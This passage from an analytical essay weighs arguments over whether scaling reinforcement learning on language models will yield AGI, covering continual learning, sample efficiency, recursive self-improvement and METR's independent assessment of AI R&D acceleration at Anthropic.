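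Brown thinks there is room to go much further. He asks how much people would pay for inference that produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, or new life-saving drugs. He also expects billions of persistent agents that specialize and share knowledge, as people did in building civilization. He doesn't tie any of this to a threshold for AGI. When an interviewer asked him to define intelligence, he said he had no great answer, according to The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*.

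The history of poker and Go is good evidence that extra inference compute can do what a larger model alone could not. But both games have fixed rules, so a program can calculate what follows from a move and determine for certain who won. No such rules let a program calculate whether a chemist's plan for a new drug will work. Longer thinking also can't supply a fact that the model lacks, although an agent with tools may be able to look it up or run an experiment. Brown's argument supports the view that RL is a direct route to general intelligence only if RL can teach models to plan well in domains without the fixed rules and clear outcomes of games.

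### RL as a second round of pretraining

Amodei expects this because he has seen something like it before. In 2017 he argued in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" that clever techniques matter far less than a few basic ingredients, including computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as training grows. Such objectives include predicting the next token and, in RL, reaching a goal.

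He told Patel in February 2026 that RL was now scaling just as pretraining had. Results on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw this across a wide variety of RL tasks. This claim is about tasks the model trains on. He turned to the history of OpenAI's first GPT models, which he watched from inside the company, to address transfer to other tasks.

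Amodei thinks RL is moving from narrow to broad training, as pretraining did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from web pages on many subjects, which OpenAI gathered by following links on Reddit, and it began to generalize. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact list. RL started with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he expects generalization to increase as a result.

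Patel objected that companies are paying for environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as Slack, when a person with general ability doesn't need a special course for each one. Amodei answered that developers want enough variety for the model to cope with skills they left out. He said they aren't trying to cover every skill, just as pretraining never tried to cover every way of putting words together.

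The analogy is a serious reason to expect transfer, but the two cases differ. Web text was nearly free and already covered almost every subject, whereas each RL environment takes work to build and needs its own way of judging success. GPT-2's breadth may also have come partly from how much its training data covered. A new list of houses is less unfamiliar than it first appears to a model that has read about house prices and seen many tables. RL would have to achieve similar breadth with far fewer environments than the web has pages.

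Amodei has doubts about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He is "almost certain" that a path exists because, he says, models already generalize substantially from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He gave no measurements with that remark. He put the chance of reaching his country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, and called one to three years closer to a 50/50 hunch. Asked about the present, he said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI."

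### Experience in place of human text

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) defend a version of this view in which human text matters much less. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL. They argue that models have nearly used up the high-quality human data that could still improve them, and that human data can't include proofs nobody has found yet. In their view, a stronger agent needs data that improves as the agent does, which it can get by acting and observing the results.

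Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach beyond mathematics. Their agents would learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. They would act on the world through software and instruments, and might eventually reason in forms more efficient than human language.

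The rewards would also change. In RL from human feedback, an expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, so the agent can't learn to make a better cake than the expert can recognize from a recipe. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted. They call this a grounded reward because it is based on a consequence of the action. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a single reward, and the weight given to each could be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

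This would greatly widen the third premise, because people already measure costs, exam results, crop yields and much else. It would also replace part of the fourth, because an agent that learns from the world depends less on developers to foresee and build every environment. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology is a sufficient foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms". Because of that condition, their view supports continuing with current methods less strongly than Amodei's does. Sutton has also become a prominent critic of language models.

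The practical difficulty is that real-world feedback can be slow. A proof checker returns results quickly, so AlphaProof could learn from 100 million proofs. If a fitness plan takes a month to show results, one user provides 12 results a year, and collecting 100 million in a year would take over 8 million users. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents mastered simulations but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents that operate computers, together with better RL methods, to do so. An agent that already knows a lot could learn from far fewer results, but much of its ability would still come from the human text in its pretraining.

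### Brockman and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has gone further than Amodei. In the spring of 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models can go, saying "it is going to go to AGI." At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he predicted that people would later say AGI was created around then. Live Science quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model."

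Greg Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report that Siegler quotes (2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then gave his own opinion: "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

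OpenAI did not formally declare that it had achieved AGI. When a reporter asked whether it was doing so, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials don't claim AGI either. Days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

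Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reported that Brockman pointed to old mathematical problems that models had solved and to the models' usefulness in the economy and in private life. Even if Astra is as capable as he believes, that doesn't show that RL made it so. OpenAI credits advances in pretraining and alignment as well as RL, and Fried notes that Astra was trained in the company's largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs.

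Most of these speakers stand to gain if investors and customers accept the view. Brockman and Brown work for OpenAI, as Yao did when he wrote his essay. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported first funding round of about $1 billion, according to a profile of him, *Era of Experience* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also calls Astra AGI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

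Amodei says Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", but he also has a financial reason to avoid overconfidence. He says that if he bought computing power on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, being wrong by one year could bankrupt the company. He attributes his caution to doubt about how quickly customers will adopt the technology, so we can't infer much from it about his confidence in the technology itself. The people with a stake in the view also see experiments that outsiders don't, which is a reason both to take their reports seriously and to want the measurements published.

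### What would refute the premise about transfer

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that wider training produces wider transfer. Without it, the other premises would still imply that developers could build an excellent system for any job they could turn into an environment with a reliable judge. Doing this one occupation at a time might eventually satisfy OpenAI's Charter, which asks for most economically valuable work. It would not satisfy a definition that requires a system to handle unfamiliar tasks, and it would not work for Amodei's hardest cases, where nobody can readily judge success.

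A direct test would train models on some kinds of task and test them on others. Suppose a developer sorts 100 kinds of task into 60 for training and 40 for testing only, then trains copies of one base model on 10, 30 and all 60 of the training kinds, with the same total amount of RL each time. If success on the 40 test kinds rises from 20% to 30% to 45%, training on more kinds of task is producing wider transfer. If it stays near 20% while scores on the training tasks rise sharply, the premise fails over that range. The copies must share a base model because better pretraining could otherwise explain the gain. The test kinds must also differ substantially from the training kinds, since a new spreadsheet program would barely count as a new kind of work for a model trained on Excel.

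If a test showed no improvement, a defender could say that the training was still too narrow, just as someone who had tested only GPT-1 might have given up on pretraining too early. The analogy with GPT-2 doesn't establish how many environments are enough, so defenders could always give this reply unless they named a number, or a rate of improvement, before the test. The reply would become much less believable if repeated tests showed no improvement as the range of training grew.

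Amodei has described a failure in which models master verifiable tasks and many of the gains carry over to other tasks, but never fully cover them. Such models might write nearly all the world's software but still produce mediocre novels and research plans. Developers' demand for new training environments would be a less precise sign of whether RL is becoming general. If it is, they should need fewer new environments for each new use they sell. If they still need a new set for almost every program and profession, their models are gaining skills mainly where somebody has built the training for them.

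## The view that a necessary kind of learning is still missing

Developers still build new training environments for individual programs and professions, and some researchers take this as a sign that their models lack an ability that people have. Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever accept language models as a possible basis for AGI but think something important is missing. Patel says the models lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience gained while a system is in use, and human sample efficiency, which is the ability to acquire a skill from as little experience as people need. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus go further and think language models are the wrong basis for AGI.

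### Patel's dilemma

Two months before he questioned Amodei about Slack, Patel published the argument behind the question. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is puzzled by people who expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about scaling up RL. By AGI he means roughly a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers use RL to rehearse particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel.
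2. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
3. If they will, the rehearsal is pointless, because a model could pick up each skill when a job called for it, as people do.
4. If they won't, AGI is not near, because nearly every job depends on things a worker learns while doing it.

Patel supports the fourth step with a conversation he heard at a dinner. A biologist said that her work had lately involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked what makes the biologist valuable. A model trained on her lab's slides would need more training for slides prepared by another lab, and more again for the next small task. If her job includes 100 such tasks and an engineer needs two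 weeks to build the training for each, replacing her would take nearly four years of engineering, while a new colleague might need only a few corrections.

Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares today's training with expert systems, an earlier kind of AI. Programmers built those systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. Companies now pay doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked answers for models to learn from. Millidge concludes that such models "still lack the critical core of learning that an actual AGI must possess". His comparison fits the cost of collecting expert knowledge better than it fits the abilities of the resulting systems. An expert system could do nothing outside its rules, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge and can often handle questions that differ somewhat from its examples.

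Automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so Patel also infers from the spending that the companies don't expect their models to pick up such skills unaided. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast found the spending weak evidence for this, because a company may simply want to sell specialized models to customers who pay well.

### Why a model doesn't learn while people use it

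Developers stop adjusting a model's parameters when they release it. A user's corrections can change the model's answers for the rest of a session, because they become part of the text it predicts from, but they don't change the parameters. In his June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel describes writing an article with a language model. Its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and became useful as the session came to include more of his rewrites, but this improvement was lost when the session ended.

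Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes passed from one student to the next. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play, fails, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student, equally new to the instrument, reads the notes and tries. He says no student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

Letting a model keep learning is hard because a neural network stores what it knows across all its parameters, so adjusting them for new material can destroy old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and largely separately while the neocortex changes gradually. According to the article, a company might keep a model fixed even if it could prevent forgetting, because users could teach it to be racist.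 Companies are therefore partly choosing to leave continual learning out of their products, so its absence doesn't by itself show how far the research has come.

### How much experience a model needs

Learning on the job also requires learning from little data, because a single job supplies little. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 74,000 times as many, and a corpus of 100 trillion would be 500,000 times as many.

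Patel argues against the usual explanations for this gap. Evolution might count as humanity's pretraining, but the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far less than a large model's parameters. People also take in a great deal through their senses, but blind and deaf people, who take in much less, are just as intelligent.

A third explanation is that brains are larger than models, since larger models learn more from each token. Patel tests it with a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

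loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides computation between size and data to minimize the loss, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would reduce the parameter term to zero, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. The model would then need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel puts this factor at about 10, which is far smaller than a gap of 74,000. However, the formula describes text prediction and can't be used to estimate how quickly a pretrained model learns a new skill.

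*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that unfair comparisons account for most of the gap between how much data people and deep learning systems need. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer recognize things like ladders and spikes. People's completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, largely because they could no longer use what they already knew about such objects.

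The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied under the post that the comparison favors people even after allowing for this. He argued that no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he said, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what the makers of self-driving cars have done. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The two disagree mainly about how much is missing and whether making existing methods larger could supply most of it.

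### Tasks that can't be repeated

Poor sample efficiency matters less when a developer can produce unlimited practice. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from June 2026, Patel explains where that is possible. He begins with the fact that models had improved much more slowly at operating computers than at mathematics and code, even though a program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop.

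He gives some familiar reasons, such as the shortage of good training data with images and the length of video, which takes up about a million tokens an hour. But he thinks people underrate another reason, which he calls grindability. A task is grindable if many copies of a model can attempt it from an identical starting point, as often as the developer likes. For programming, a developer can give a thousand agents their own copies of the same files. The developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

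Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had described the same requirement in November 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he said an environment has to be "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable". The first two matter because GRPO grades each attempt against other attempts at the same task, and a task that happens only once has no other attempts to compare.

| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a developer repeat it cheaply? |
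|---|---|---|
| Add a feature to a program | Yes, by running tests | Yes, by copying the files |
| Order an item online | Yes | Only on a copy of the website |
| Win a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Write a good novel | Not reliably | Yes, by writing many drafts |

This directly challenges the premise that RL works wherever somebody can judge success. Courts, markets and elections produce clear results, but a lawyer can't argue the same case a thousand times to find out which sentence persuaded the jury. Patel asks what training environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson.

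The difficulty is less serious for computer use. Developers already build copies of programs such as Slack and Gmail, and Patel expects rapid progress once coding models can build faithful copies themselves. An electorate would be much harder to copy. For such cases, supporters of RL have to rely on skills transferring from tasks that developers can repeat, and Patel doubts that they will transfer that far. He cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short texts may perform worse on long ones. He reasons that if skills don't carry over even from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office work to founding a company. The remark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it.

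### Karpathy and Sutskever

Karpathy has called RL "terrible" but said everything else is much worse, according to the summary of his interview in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He objects that a single reward for a successful answer also reinforces the wrong turns in it. But he also wrote in December 2025, as Willison records, that RLVR had led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He considers the remaining problems difficult but tractable.

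Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, is more worried about generalization. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He suggests that this could help explain why they do well on tests and then disappoint in real work. In his account, developers want good scores at release, so they design RL training with the tests in mind. If what the models learn doesn't extend far beyond that training, the scores will overstate what they can do elsewhere, even if nobody cheats. This is only a proposed explanation, and a developer could weaken it by showing equally large gains on work that nobody had in mind when designing the training.

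### Does the dilemma hold?

Patel's third step is too strong. A company may expect models that learn on the job within two years and still profit from teaching its current model Excel. Training that costs $10 million and adds two cents of value to each of a billion sessions brings in $20 million, even if a later model makes it obsolete. Patel accepts much of this. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that training can be absurdly inefficient and still pay, because developers spread the cost over billions of sessions. He had also granted in December that building in fluency with common tools makes sense. He objects that training in advance can't supply what a worker needs to know about one particular company.

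The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that rehearsal is how models come to learn on the job. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn, and proposed checking whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster without further training. For example, a tester could give an unfamiliar accounting program to two models, one trained in 10 environments and one in 100, and count the attempts each needs to use the program reliably. If the first model needed 50 attempts and the second needed 5, the rehearsal would have been far from pointless. Patel himself says that how well RLVR generalizes is an open empirical question.

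Some researchers expect learning within a session to be enough. Patel cites the common claim that a new employee takes six months to become productive, and asks whether those months could fit into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. Six months is about 1,000 working hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that is 2 million words, close to the 1 to 2 million tokens that several models could already handle by early 2026.

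Memory is a bigger obstacle. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context. Two million tokens would need 640 gigabytes for a single user. If the model also had to process video of its user's screen, at a million tokens an hour, it would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress this data, so the figures will fall. Patel also objects that keeping everything is a poor way to learn, because people improve by condensing experience into a few lessons.

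Models can condense experience too, by writing notes to themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz makes largely this argument in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the June 2025 essay. Patel had complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement they had made together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do. He says he could eventually write a program that made a robot play even the saxophone almost perfectly. Patel was still unconvinced in August 2026, and repeated that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they carry only written notes from one session to the next.

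Mowshowitz's answer works for anything people can put into words, such as a formatting rule or the history of a decision, which includes much office work. It works less well for an editor's sense of which clip an audience will enjoy. His robot example also doesn't fully answer Patel's objection, which is about having to build something for every skill. The robot would play well because somebody had written a program for that one skill.

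Running many copies of a model might make up for slow learning. A reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a hypothetical large group of AI agents that notices which skills it lacks, builds the training environments and updates the shared model. If the group needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but has 10,000 copies collecting it, it learns the skill in a tenth of the time a person would take. The approach is still limited by grindability. Even according to the reply, it wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

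The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that human learning is fundamentally different from RL. He argues that people notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and that they do this better than models because they judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each case. If so, the gap could close gradually as models improve at both. Others expect automated AI researchers to close it. Patel found that implausible in December 2025 but changed his view in November 2026.

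These replies show that RL training can be compatible with forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. They are weaker against the fourth step, which depends on the definition of AGI. Training a system on the tasks that many jobs share might be enough to meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but a system that forgot every session would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### Attempts to build continual learning

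The workarounds in commercial use by January 2026 included small add-on sets of trainable parameters. Transformer compares these to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google's researchers had tried changing the model itself. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own parameters whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, which they published in November 2025, gives a model some layers that change quickly in response to new information and others that change slowly to preserve what it has already learned.

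HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, outperformed standard models on several benchmarks and forgot less. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said it wasn't a breakthrough. He said a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, and that nobody had demonstrated this. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, also doubted that his results were enough.

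By June 2026, much of the discussion was about on-policy self-distillation, which Patel explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Suppose a model spends a week on a company's accounts and learns from corrections how that company classifies its expenses. The model with the week's record in its context is the teacher, and the same model without the record is the student. The student tries to classify a new expense, and at each token a program compares the two versions' probabilities and adjusts the student toward the teacher. If the method works, the student can then classify the company's expenses correctly without the record.

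Self-distillation needs no automatic check of the result, and it gives feedback on every token, while RLVR gives one reward for the whole attempt. It also aims to teach the model the lessons of the session, whereas training the model to reproduce the record of the session would teach it to recite what happened. But self-distillation can transfer only what the model learned during the session. The feedback also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows a path the teacher would not have taken. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward.

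He explains why the method ought to work but gives no results for a leading model. His example of continual learning in a product is much narrower. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, keeps learning from over 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits people accept. Patel had not yet seen a model that learned different things for different users, which the biologist's lab would need.

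Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel expected developers to release something under that name in 2026 but to need another 5 to 10 years to match people. A first product would therefore fit both forecasts. A better test is how much a system improves over months in a job its developer didn't prepare it for.

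### Language models as the wrong basis

Doubts about the whole approach were common when reasoning models were new. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since developers at the time had only begun to apply RL to long tasks with tools. The 76% also includes both people who thought language models needed something added and people who would have started from something else.

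Sutton belongs to the second group. He argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that a language model learns what a person would say next but not what happens as a result of saying it. For him, learning means predicting the outcome of an action, taking the action and adjusting to the result. An agent that did this would need no separate training phase, because it would learn throughout its life, as animals do.

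RL partly meets Sutton's objection, because R1-Zero learned from the results of its own attempts. But it attempted only a fixed set of questions, and it stopped learning when training ended. The rest of his objection is close to Patel's, except that Patel sees human text as a useful start, while Sutton thinks a model trained on it is confined to concepts that people already have. Patel illustrates the worry with a model trained on everything written before 1900, which he thinks would probably not have come up with relativity. This is a hard standard, since almost no physicist of the time came up with relativity.

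LeCun's main concern is that language models lack a world model, which predicts how an agent's actions will change a situation. An agent with a good world model can compare plans by imagining their results before acting. LeCun thinks text contains too little about the physical world to teach this and would rather train on video. His systems predict a simplified description of what comes next, for example that a car approaching a red light will stop. They don't predict every pixel, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as the developers of language models have in theirs.

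His case is stronger for robots than for office work, where text and code describe much of what an agent has to deal with. Several definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, and a language model might meet those definitions without understanding how objects move. Still, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which is otherwise optimistic about current methods, also points out that RLVR has no learned world model to plan with. It lists training a good world model among the unsolved problems.

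Marcus's objection is about abstraction and goes back to the 1990s. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers but used only even numbers, which end in 0. A person given those examples would conclude that the rule is to copy the number. When Marcus gave the network 1111, it returned 1110. It had learned what its examples had in common rather than the general rule. Marcus thinks much larger networks are still unreliable for the same reason when a problem differs from those in their training. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

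Today's models copy numbers without trouble, so we can't use the old experiment to judge how far the weakness persists. Developers have also partly adopted Marcus's remedy by giving models tools. A model that writes a short program to multiply two large numbers gets an exact answer, because the program applies the rule in every case. Marcus sees this use of tools as support for his position. If a language model together with its tools can count as AGI, he could be right about neural networks and developers could still reach AGI with a system built around one. The model would still have to recognize which rule an unfamiliar problem requires, and a calculator can't help with that.

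## The view that automating AI research is enough

An AI system that learns slowly on the job might still be good at the research that produces faster learners. RL makes models good at work that somebody can check and repeat, and much AI research is work of this kind. A researcher changes the training code, runs it and sees whether the new model scores better than the old one. If models become good enough at this, they could find the missing methods themselves, including a way to keep learning while in use. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

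This argument requires less of RL than Amodei's does. RL only has to produce models that are excellent at AI research and engineering, so skills learned in office work don't have to transfer to founding a company. However, the models' discoveries then have to lead to a general system.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel found this view implausible in December 2025. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a higher standard than his earlier definition of AGI (automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs). He now thinks AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

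Models went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in about three years, and this progress did much to change Patel's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that there is very little evidence that these systems can come up with powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the problems without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or the model smarter, so it could gain a great deal from thousands of modest ideas without new theory.

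Sholto Douglas gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences, and Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, a tireless system that knew the literature might have found it by combining published ideas. But the right combination is easier to see in hindsight. Researchers in 2015 could have combined published ideas in many ways, most of which would probably have failed, and a system with no sense of which to try would have had to train a model to test each one.

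AI research is also grindable in Patel's sense, at least on a small scale, because a developer can repeat a small training run cheaply. Large runs are harder to repeat because they cost so much.

### What he still believes

Patel answered his critics on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor, and he doesn't think it could automate all white-collar work. He therefore still accepts the reason behind the fourth step of his old dilemma, that nearly every job depends on things a worker learns while doing it, but he no longer concludes that AGI must be far away.

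Patel argues that GPT-6 may be narrow, but it does basically everything much better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between those two models, and to produce a system that is general in the way people are. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so this would mean roughly six times the average pace of those years. Speed alone wouldn't be enough, because by his own account the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 didn't give models the ability to learn on the job. The same amount of progress again will do so only if the research produces something new.

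Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a measure before a system can improve on it. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that a real improvement in learning shows up on many measures at once. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

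The video-game measure shows why Wu's objection still matters. GPT-6 Astra did very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, yet Patel still wouldn't give GPT-6 his video editor's job. A research system could raise scores on such games without producing a model that learns on the job. Observing a model in a real job for months would be a better test, but waiting for the results would make automated research much slower.

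Wu also said that improvement depends on data and training environments. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in any other field, so Patel expects an automated researcher to be able to do it too. This is a good answer to Wu for pretraining, but for RL, companies still rely on paid specialists from other fields, and it is less clear that a system skilled only in machine learning could replace them.

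### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Patel's case begins with evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining, RL and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

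METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in its document on Haiku 5.5, a released model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

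METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, on a simple reading AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

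People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to his summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

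RL improves performance most on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The benchmark index favors these tasks, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. Infobae also reports METR's concern that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

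Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access. One reason to take the finding seriously is that it surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

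On the same day, METR published a review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

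### What the companies' own figures measure

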